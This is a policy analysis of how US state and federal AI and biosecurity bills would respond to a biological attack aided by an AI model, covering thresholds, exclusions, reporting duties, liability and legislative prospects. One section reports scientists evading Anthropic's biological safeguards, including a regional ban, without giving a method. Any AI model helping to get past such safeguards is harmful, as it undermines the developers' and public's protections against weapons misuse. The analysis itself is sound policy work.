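An attack that makes 20 people ill falls below the casualty threshold in every state law and in the FRONTIER Act. It could still qualify by causing more than $1 billion in property damage, but that is a very large sum for an attack of this size. Even an attack on the scale of the anthrax letters, which led to the Bioterrorism Act, would probably not count as catastrophic harm under any of these texts.

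The model could still pose a catastrophic risk if the same help could foreseeably have hurt more than 50 people and the attack hurt fewer for other reasons. That risk would be enough for an emergency order. It is less clear whether the developer must report the attack, because that depends on what it means for a catastrophic risk to "materialize".

On a narrow reading, the risk materializes only when more than 50 people are dead or seriously hurt, because the definition describes a risk of that much harm. On a broader reading, the risk was that the model would help somebody carry out an attack, and it materialized when the model did so and 20 people were harmed. The narrow reading fits the definition's wording better, but a cautious developer would probably report anyway, since reports are confidential and wrongly deciding not to report could bring a fine.

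The number of patients may grow over time, for example from 20 on Monday to 60 by the following week, particularly if the disease spreads from person to person. The FRONTIER Act's deadline starts when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the duty could begin well after the first cases. Investigators might also disagree about whether later infections belong to the same "single incident".

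### Sixty ill, with help also available online

The attack caused enough casualties to qualify, but both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act exclude publicly accessible information. If everything useful in the attacker's conversations was already on ordinary websites, the attack would not count under either text. The developer would then have no incident to report, and the Secretary would have no basis for an order against the model.

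The exclusion covers "information that a frontier model outputs", and a long exchange in which a model corrects a user's mistakes is arguably more than information. The Congressional Research Service describes the potential uplift from AI as an increase in a person's "knowledge or skills", and a model could improve a beginner's skills a good deal using only public facts. That argument is stronger under SB 53, where the test is whether the assistance was expert-level, than under the FRONTIER Act, where the test is whether the assistance itself was public.

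The developer would have to judge first, and would have an incentive to find a public source for each answer. Nobody could settle the question reliably within the 72 hours the FRONTIER Act allows.

### Sixty ill, with help from a specialized biology model

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act cover only general-purpose models. Their duties would not apply to the developer of a model that works only with biological sequences, even if its training used more than 10^26 operations, and most such models use far less. This is the clearest gap among the five cases. Governor Newsom had it in mind when he objected to SB 1047's focus on large models.

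The gap narrows if the attacker also used a general-purpose model, for instance to run the biology software and interpret its results. The FRONTIER Act excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software only if the frontier model "did not materially contribute". The developer of the general-purpose model could then have duties even though the biology software produced the dangerous design.

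Two earlier federal texts dealt with specialized models directly. President Biden's 2023 order set a lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Senator Romney's S. 5616 did not require a model to be general-purpose, and it included models "designed to produce outputs relating to biology" if they met its other conditions. The Secretary of Commerce would have recommended changes to the bill's definition at least every two years, based on what models could do. A sponsor who wanted to close the gap could copy the bill's wording on biology, but would have to pair it with a computing threshold low enough to include small models.

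The FRONTIER Act would still not stop officials from trying export controls or another existing law against the biology model, because the clause that makes emergency orders the only way to restrict a model for imminent catastrophic risk applies only to frontier models.

### Sixty ill, with help from a foreign downloadable model

The FRONTIER Act covers any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", and its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify. A foreign company that published the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would probably be a frontier developer. If the company had used fewer operations, the result would be the same as for the specialized biology model.

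The company could argue that help from its own downloadable model is "publicly available" and so falls within a loophole in the FRONTIER Act's weapons clause. A court would probably reject this argument because, taken literally, it would exempt every model with published weights. SB 53 has no such loophole.

Enforcement is harder. The company cannot see what people do with its model on their own computers and might learn of the attack from the news. An emergency order would bind the company, its affiliates, and anyone who knew of the order and acted in concert with them, which might include an American website that kept distributing the weights. The order would not bind people who had already downloaded the model and had no connection with the company.

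Fines would have little effect on a company with no American assets. California could impose its civil penalty only if the company's annual revenue exceeded $500 million, but the FRONTIER Act's fines for failing to report apply to frontier developers of any size.

### The other bills

S. 3741, the Cotton-Klobuchar bill on screening DNA orders, sets no casualty threshold, does not define an AI model and does not require incident reports. In all five cases, the result would depend on whether the attacker bought synthetic DNA or a synthesis machine from a covered seller, and whether the seller had done the required checks. If the seller had not, the Attorney General could sue even over a plot that hurt nobody. Neither a seller that had screened the order properly but been deceived nor the AI developer would owe anything.

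The bill is therefore the only one of these texts that treats the specialized model and the foreign model like any other. It does not provide for emergency orders, but the U.S. Senate text includes a faster procedure for provisionally adding dangerous sequences to the screening list. After an attack, the Commerce Department could use that procedure to make sellers look for similar orders.

The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts would apply mainly before an attack, by requiring approval or compliance with government standards before a model's release. An attack would call the decision to allow the release into question. In the stopped plot, the SAFE AI Act's government evaluators would already be inside the company and might learn of the misuse without a formal report. Senator Schiff described the MONITOR Act as oversight of "the most advanced" AI development, according to Targeted News Service. If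 that means models trained with the most computing, this bill too would miss a specialized biology model. A foreign developer could decline to seek approval and publish its model's weights abroad, where Americans could still download them.

### Who would pay

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act fine developers for violating their requirements, but not because a model contributed to an attack. A company that followed its framework, reported on time and obeyed every order could owe the government nothing, even if its model contributed to an attack that made 60 people seriously ill.

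Victims would have to sue under general law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a blueprint for regulation, argues that liability for severe harm is what would give a developer's other obligations consequences. The FRONTIER Act protects licensed verifiers from such suits, but not developers. Victims could sue a verifier only for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, not carelessness, and would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

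The SAFE AI Act's liability rule goes further, but it fits an escaped AI agent better than a model that advised an attacker. The attacker would face prosecution under the existing biological weapons law if investigators could prove intent.

### Why the thresholds are high

Legislators had reasons to set the threshold at more than 50 casualties. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called frontier risks "speculative and remote" for now, though possibly catastrophic, and contrasted them with the common harms of automated decision systems. A high threshold confines special rules to rare disasters and leaves ordinary crimes to the police and courts. It also limits the number of reports a small office must read and weakens companies' objection that the law is intrusive.

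A casualty count is also fairly definite. The Institute for Security and Technology discusses how hard it is to define a reportable "critical" incident and cites the federal law on reporting cyberattacks as a precedent. Congress passed that law in 2022 but left the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to decide which attacks counted, and the agency did not publish a proposed definition until 2024.

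The main criticism is that casualties are a poor measure of a model's contribution. Aum Shinrikyo's mistakes in releasing sarin kept deaths in Tokyo low, and an attacker with excellent help from a model could make similar mistakes. Small and failed attacks are also the best warning of larger ones.

The claim that the risk is speculative is also weaker than it was. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes the California expert group's finding that evidence of CBRN risks from novices using AI had grown in the few months since its draft report. Legislators could meet much of this criticism by keeping the high threshold for suspending a model, which is costly for the company and its customers, and setting a much lower one for reporting incidents.

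The exclusion for public information follows instead from the idea of marginal risk. Few people would want to hold a developer responsible for repeating a library textbook. Without the exclusion, developers would also have a reason to refuse ordinary biology questions from students and researchers.

Critics can reply that the exclusion treats scattered facts as equivalent to the guidance a model makes from them. Also, if prosecutors put an attacker's conversations with the model into the public court record after an attack, the help the model gave would become publicly accessible. The developer could then argue that its model no longer posed a catastrophic risk, even though more people would now know what to ask. Sealing the record would avoid this, as would limiting the exclusion to information that was public before the incident.

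### The scientists in Anthropic's report

The working scientists who got around Anthropic's biological safeguards are a borderline case. According to the Congressional Research Service, the safeguards they evaded included a ban on users in certain regions.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes five biological case studies from it and says the company banned accounts and strengthened its safeguards. KEYT, a California television station, reports that Anthropic found about 35 "distinct research efforts" with potentially concerning activity in a 30-day period. The company could not be certain whether the people behind them meant harm or were doing legitimate research.

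SB 53 was in force for most of that time but would not have required Anthropic to report these cases as critical safety incidents. Nobody was known to have been harmed, and the scientists got past controls on the service but did not obtain the model's weights. The FRONTIER Act does not define "weapon", and it is doubtful whether research by people with no proven hostile purpose amounts to creating one. The computing threshold might also matter, because Anthropic names its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models in the report's misuse cases, and Haiku is the smallest.

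The RAISE Act, which does not take effect until January 2027, would have led to the same result, as would the incident clause in the July text of the FRONTIER Act. But that bill would probably have required a developer of Anthropic's size to have a verifier, and the verifier might have had to tell the government if the evasions undermined its earlier assessment.

S. 3741 would have applied to the cases only if the scientists had bought DNA from a company that also served American customers. Its checks might not have stopped them, since scientists often have the backing of legitimate institutions, and the bill allows faster review for institutional customers with a good record.

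The June draft of the Great American AI Act fits best because it listed a failure of a company's risk-mitigation measures as a critical safety incident, and users who get around biological safeguards have arguably exposed such a failure. Anthropic would have had 15 days to report each incident. It did share intelligence with the authorities where it thought this appropriate, but the public account came up to nine months after the activity.

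But if all 35 research efforts had counted under that clause, and the pace had continued, one company would have sent the government about 420 reports a year, quite possibly most of them about lawful science.

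## Which draft a biological incident would carry into law

The first new law after a biological incident involving AI might well come from a state. In Congress, the most likely result is a law on orders for synthetic DNA, even if the public was mostly talking about AI. A frontier AI bill would probably become federal law only if the incident caused mass casualties, early evidence showed that a model had helped, and either the president was willing to sign the bill or two-thirds of each chamber voted to override a veto. After a near-miss, Congress would most likely hold hearings but pass no law.

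### The candidates

The table applies the five questions about text, fit, sponsors, vehicles and opponents to the proposals as they stood in early December 2026.

| Candidate | Finished text? | Fits the harm? | Both parties? | Larger bill to carry it? | Who could stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3741 (Cotton-Klobuchar), with H.R. 10197 in the House | Nearly | Yes, if the attacker ordered DNA | Yes | Defense, funding or health bill | Leaders of one committee in each chamber |
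| Bills on standards, biological data and assessments | Yes | Weakly | Mostly | Easy to attach | Few have a reason to |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Summary only, though the July text is complete | Yes, if a large model helped | Not at present | None yet | 41 senators, the president |
| MONITOR Act | Yes | Yes, if a large model helped | No | None yet | 41 senators, the president |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes, if a large model helped | One Republican | None yet | 41 senators, the president |
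| Amendments to state laws | Short changes, many already drafted | Yes, if a large model helped | Not needed | Not needed | Governors |

The Cotton-Klobuchar bill does well on everything except fit with the incident, which depends on the attacker's method. Several Americans charged over biological agents had made ricin, a poison from castor beans that requires no synthetic DNA. After a ricin plot, the bill's sponsors would have to argue that the next attacker might order DNA to make a virus. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants a merged version of the two bills to let NIST test screening software against AI-designed sequences. That provision would let sponsors present a DNA bill as a response to AI.

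The bills on standards, data and assessments would pass easily but would hardly look like a response to an attack. H.R. 3029, on voluntary screening standards, is the furthest along. The House has passed it, so until January 3 it needs only a Senate vote, which takes minutes if no senator objects.

The three frontier proposals face the same opponents and differ mainly in how complete they are. In a crisis, members of Congress might go back to the July version of the FRONTIER Act, because it has a full text and had Republican support. One of its Republican sponsors, Scott Franklin of Florida, praised it for "focusing only on the handful of companies" at the frontier, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That version is the easiest frontier bill to revive, but it also overrides state laws, and many safety groups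 opposed it.

Senators have already tried to pass shorter bills. On September 29, 2026, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to approve by unanimous consent a bill creating an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Warner called the request "as pared down as possible", but Ted Cruz objected, and a single objection blocks a unanimous consent request (Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026)). The Senate also blocked John Kennedy's kill switch bill that month. Cruz will still be able to object after he loses his committee chairmanship in January.

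The three states that have frontier laws can amend them without attaching the changes to a larger bill or winning Republican votes. President Trump's opposition has not deterred legislators. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after he warned them not to.

### Bills that could carry a proposal

At the end of November, Congress had two must-pass bills on its list. One was the annual defense authorization bill, which the House had passed on July 22 by 216 votes to 212. Most Democrats opposed it because of the war in Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version a week earlier for the same reason (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). House Republicans had also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, a voter identification bill that lacked the votes to pass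 the Senate. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House's bill with a Senate text that only a committee had approved.

In several recent years, committee leaders have solved this kind of problem by negotiating a final text in private and bringing it to each chamber for one vote. They would be reluctant to reopen that text in December for a DNA mandate that belongs to another committee. A foiled plot probably wouldn't change their minds, though an attack might.

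The other was a bill to fund the government after December 11. On November 30, Congress had less than three weeks of scheduled work left, with a farm bill, nominations and permitting reform also pending, according to Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was still a draft for markup in mid-November, so another short extension was more likely than full-year funding. Leaders usually keep new policy out of short extensions, but an extension into 2027 would set a new deadline, and Democrats would write the next funding bill.

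Pandemic preparedness legislation would suit a biological proposal better than either of these. Congress passed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act in 2006 and renewed it in 2013 and 2019. Several of its powers lapsed in September 2023, and congressional leaders dropped a renewal from a year-end funding deal in December 2024. Politico's list of urgent business for late 2026, which Political Wire quotes, does not include a renewal. If Congress takes up a renewal in 2027, the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which already has H.R. 10197, would handle it.

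A large biological attack would also create its own must-pass bill, because hospitals, laboratories and investigators would need money. Congress approved $40 billion in emergency money three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Few members would vote against such a bill just because someone had added a short provision on DNA orders.

### What the president has said

In September 2026, Trump called the alarm over advanced AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He added that the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Before the midterms, he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority (Giella, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, 2026).

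On September 29, Trump and technology executives signed something milder, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which lists steps that companies should take and adds that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". After an attack, he could cite that sentence to justify signing a bill on outside audits without admitting that he had changed his mind.

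A DNA screening bill would be even easier for the president to accept. The White House issued its November screening policy under one of his executive orders, and Senator Cotton, a Republican, leads the Senate bill that would extend screening to private buyers.

Trump had also said by July that he would sign no other legislation until Congress sent him the SAVE America Act. While Congress is in session, a bill the president leaves unsigned becomes law after ten days, not counting Sundays. If Congress adjourns for good before the ten days are up, the unsigned bill dies and members cannot override him. A bill that reached Trump at the very end of December could fail this way.

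The defense bill offers some protection against an ordinary veto. Congress overrode Trump only once in his first term, on January 1, 2021, to enact a defense bill.

### An incident before January 3, 2027

If police announced in mid-December that they had stopped a plot and that the suspect had consulted a chatbot, Republicans would still control both chambers. Speaker Mike Johnson said of AI companies in September that "they can self-regulate", and his party's leaders would have about two weeks to act and no obvious reason to change course. H.R. 3029 is the only biosecurity bill in the group that could realistically pass, and a sponsor would have to persuade every senator not to object. Lawmakers would more likely leave the matter to the next Congress.

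If the attacker instead made 20 people ill, leaders would probably add response money to the funding bill. They could add a screening mandate only if the Senate Commerce and House Energy and Commerce committees agreed within days. The administration would find it simpler to move up the October 2027 date when its own screening policy takes full effect. But NIST has to write the standards first, so officials could not move the date up very far.

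If a biological incident killed hundreds of people, Congress would not keep to its ordinary schedule. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, told reporters in September that the Senate should return to Washington if a "catastrophic event" related to AI happened before the election. Congress would first pass emergency funding and could add a screening mandate. It might also adopt the emergency orders in the July FRONTIER Act, since they need no new regulations. But Republican leaders could argue that the government already had the power it needed, because the Commerce Department used export controls to take two models off the market in June.

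Even the USA PATRIOT Act took five weeks to become law after the first anthrax letters. An attack in the second half of December would leave the outgoing Congress less time than that, so much of the work would pass to the new Congress, whose leaders could reintroduce a bill on their first day.

### An incident after Democrats take both houses

Maria Cantwell, who is next in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, would then matter more than any other senator. Her committee has the Cotton-Klobuchar bill and would probably also receive a frontier bill that set up a regulator in the Commerce Department. She could advance the two together or start with whichever is easier to pass. Roll Call reports that she wants strong federal standards and independent testing, and that she opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak.

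Lawmakers would take a near-miss in 2027 more seriously than one in 2026, but it would still have no victims. If the developer's filters had caught the plotter, the company would tell the committee that its safeguards had worked. States would be more likely to act, because the case would expose a specific gap in their laws, which don't require a developer to report a plot that hurt nobody. California legislators could close that gap by restoring words they deleted in 2025. All three state legislatures meet early in the year.

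A small attack would give the screening bill a real chance of passing within a year as part of a larger bill. The date of the attack would affect which one. The armed services committees usually write the defense bill in late spring and finish it in December, so an attack in March would come in time for the first draft, and one in October would come in time for the final negotiations. A frontier bill would probably get a committee vote and might pass the House. It would still need Republican votes in the Senate, and one sponsor in the House is weak evidence of how many it would get.

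After a mass-casualty incident, some Republicans would be ready to vote for rules on AI. Josh Hawley already supports mandatory testing before release, and Kennedy has written a shutdown bill. Congress would probably approve funding within days and a screening mandate within weeks or months. Frontier rules would take longer, since the Bioterrorism Act took nine months even though much of it extended existing law. Incident reports, outside audits and emergency orders would be the most likely to pass, because they resemble what the states, the companies or the administration already do. Licensing and limits on capability growth would still be harder to pass.

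### Four expectations

Some people expect a narrow biosecurity law to come first. The Nuclear Threat Initiative makes the best case for this, though it advocates such a law more than it predicts one. It notes that the text is already written, large DNA suppliers support it, and the White House has worked out much of the design. Under the November policy, suppliers to federally funded researchers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA. Synthesis machines must not run jobs that an approved screener has not authorized. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. A law would mainly extend these rules to everyone else. Hopkins also attributes some of the political momentum behind screening to past biosecurity incidents.

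A biological incident could carry a screening mandate into law despite the strongest objections, which are that the White House policy makes a law seem less urgent and that no committee has yet sent a mandate to the floor. The policy doesn't cover buyers without federal grants. If an attacker used that gap, members of Congress could hardly claim that the White House had closed it.

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who hopes for a frontier AI law, told Newsweek in November that he was "optimistic that AI safety will be a bipartisan effort." He cited his group's poll, in which 81 percent of voters wanted candidates who support AI safety, but an advocacy group's poll is weak evidence of how senators will vote. A better argument is that the July break-in led to three serious bills even though it injured nobody, so an incident that killed people could have a much larger effect.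 Some Republicans also see a political reason to act. Representative Nathaniel Moran has argued that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards if it wants to win in 2028, according to Hashim and colleagues.

But Senate Republicans were hesitant even when alarm peaked in September. John Barrasso, their second-ranking leader, said he saw no solution close enough to get a vote. Supporters could also split among three rival bills, each of which would create a new regulator over the president's opposition.

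Others expect the White House to act and Congress not to, which is roughly what Trump and Johnson have said they want. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. An administration can act within days. President Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, a law on industry and national defense, to make developers report test results, and Trump could try the same for biological risks.

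The White House already has an arrangement to build on. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by January 31. These promises are voluntary, set no deadline for finishing the audits, and cover only those six companies. The White House would almost certainly act first after any incident, but it could not provide new money on the scale a large attack would require, and members of Congress would want to vote for some.

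The most pessimistic expectation is that Congress would hold hearings and pass no law. In September, Roll Call's reporters described Congress as far from erecting guardrails. House Democrats asked Johnson that month to delay a recess until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Congress has not passed such a law since. Past incidents also support this expectation, because Congress has not passed a biosecurity law after one unless a larger attack happened around the same time.

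The main reason to doubt the pessimists is that neither the Oregon poisonings nor the laboratory accidents of 2014 killed anyone. On this evidence, they are probably right about a near-miss and have a good argument about a small attack. They have very little evidence about a large one, because the United States has never had a biological attack with mass deaths.

### When the model's role emerges late

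People could know about an attack for weeks before they learned that a model had helped. After a man blew up a Cybertruck in Las Vegas on January 1, 2025, police took six days to announce that he had used ChatGPT. After a bombing at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs that May, more than two weeks passed before court papers described the bomber's questions to an AI program. Those cases were easy to investigate because both men died at the scene and investigators knew whose devices and accounts to search. In the 2001 anthrax case, the FBI took seven years to name its suspect.

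Evidence about a model would come fastest after a near-miss, when investigators had the suspect and the laptop. It would come slowest after a large, secret attack, which is the event most likely to make Congress act, and that delay would make an AI law less likely. If the attacker had run a downloaded model at home, no company would have a record of the conversations. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) devotes a chapter to attribution and treats it as a way to deter attackers. Attribution would also determine which committee wrote the law.

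While investigators looked for the attacker, members of Congress would legislate on what they already knew. If the pathogen matched a laboratory's strain, they would tighten the select agent rules, a familiar statute that Congress has amended under pressure before. If a supplier had sold the DNA, investigators might identify the buyer from its order records before anyone had read the buyer's chats with an AI model, and the supplier would be the first company in the news. Advocates of an AI law would then need to attract public attention again when the chats came out. They might succeed, because the transcripts would be disturbing, but some members would feel that they had already dealt with the attack.

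The developer would also dispute whether its model had made a difference. After the Las Vegas explosion, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given information already available on the internet and had warned against illegal activity. A developer could offer nearly the same defense after a biological attack, and it might be true. To test it, experts would need to read the full conversations and judge what the attacker could have done without the model, but prosecutors might keep the conversations sealed until trial. Findings from an outside auditor who had examined the model before the attack could help, because they would predate the dispute.

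A developer could shorten all this by searching its own records and publishing what it found, but its lawyers would probably advise against it. The state laws require reports to officials after some attacks, but those reports are confidential.

### Is a ready draft a good thing?

Advocates usually assume that it helps to have a bill ready before an incident. Staff have had time to find its errors, companies and critics have commented on it, and members know roughly what they are voting for. If no bill is ready, a frightened Congress will usually pass something anyway rather than wait.

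When Cruz blocked Warner's bill, he told the Senate that Congress must not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner". He was also protecting a rival bill of his own whose text nobody had published, which weakens his objection to secrecy, but his objection to haste is still fair.

A weak draft could use up the chance to pass a better one. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) wrote that the policy window felt wide open and that Anthropic's draft "could slam it shut". He also thought the draft would arguably make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. If he is right, passing that draft in a crisis would protect the public less than passing nothing.

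The July FRONTIER Act poses a similar risk if there is a biological attack. It has the loophole for help that a rival model also offers, leaves out specialized biology models, and would override some state laws before the federal duties began. Members voting in the second week of an emergency would be unlikely to notice these problems. If the bill passed, companies would have good reason to defend the text as settled law.

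Expiry dates, the usual remedy, have a mixed record. Congress set many of the surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of the 16 permanent in early 2006. The deadline forced a debate and some amendments but did not restore the old law. Regular rewriting by an agency, as in the Cotton-Klobuchar bill, may work better for technical subjects.

On balance, the objection is stronger against particular drafts than against preparation. A department could correct a faulty rule under a screening law. Congress would have to pass another act to repair a frontier law that overrode the states and defined the danger badly. After the 1996 law on pathogens, such an act took five years and another attack. Sponsors can still fix the known faults before an emergency, and they should start with those that would remain after it.

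### A ranking

The order below ranks the proposals by how likely each is to become law within two years because of a biological attack. It assumes that the attack happens in 2027 and makes some people ill, and that evidence emerges within a few weeks that a general-purpose model helped. No published source ranks these proposals, so the order is an inference from their texts, sponsors and legislative vehicles.

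After a near-miss, Congress is more likely to pass no new law than to pass any of the federal candidates. After a small attack, the chance of some federal law is perhaps even. After mass casualties, a federal law of some kind is very likely, but one that binds AI developers is much less certain.

1. Amendments to state frontier laws, above all a duty to report attacks and plots that fall below the present casualty thresholds. If nobody could show that a model had helped, these would drop to the bottom half of the list.
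2. A federal screening mandate that combines the Cotton-Klobuchar bill with H.R. 10197, attached to a larger bill. This would come first if the model's role stayed unknown or the attacker had ordered DNA.
3. The bills on standards, data and assessments, as a substitute if the mandate stalled. H.R. 3029 could well pass without any attack.
4. Parts of the FRONTIER Act, most likely incident reports, outside audits and emergency orders. To win Republican votes, sponsors might have to accept some override of state laws.
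5. The SAFE AI Act, which has a Republican sponsor but would need a large new government staff. Its emergency power could pass separately.
6. The MONITOR Act, because it would ask Trump to sign a licensing law written by Schiff.
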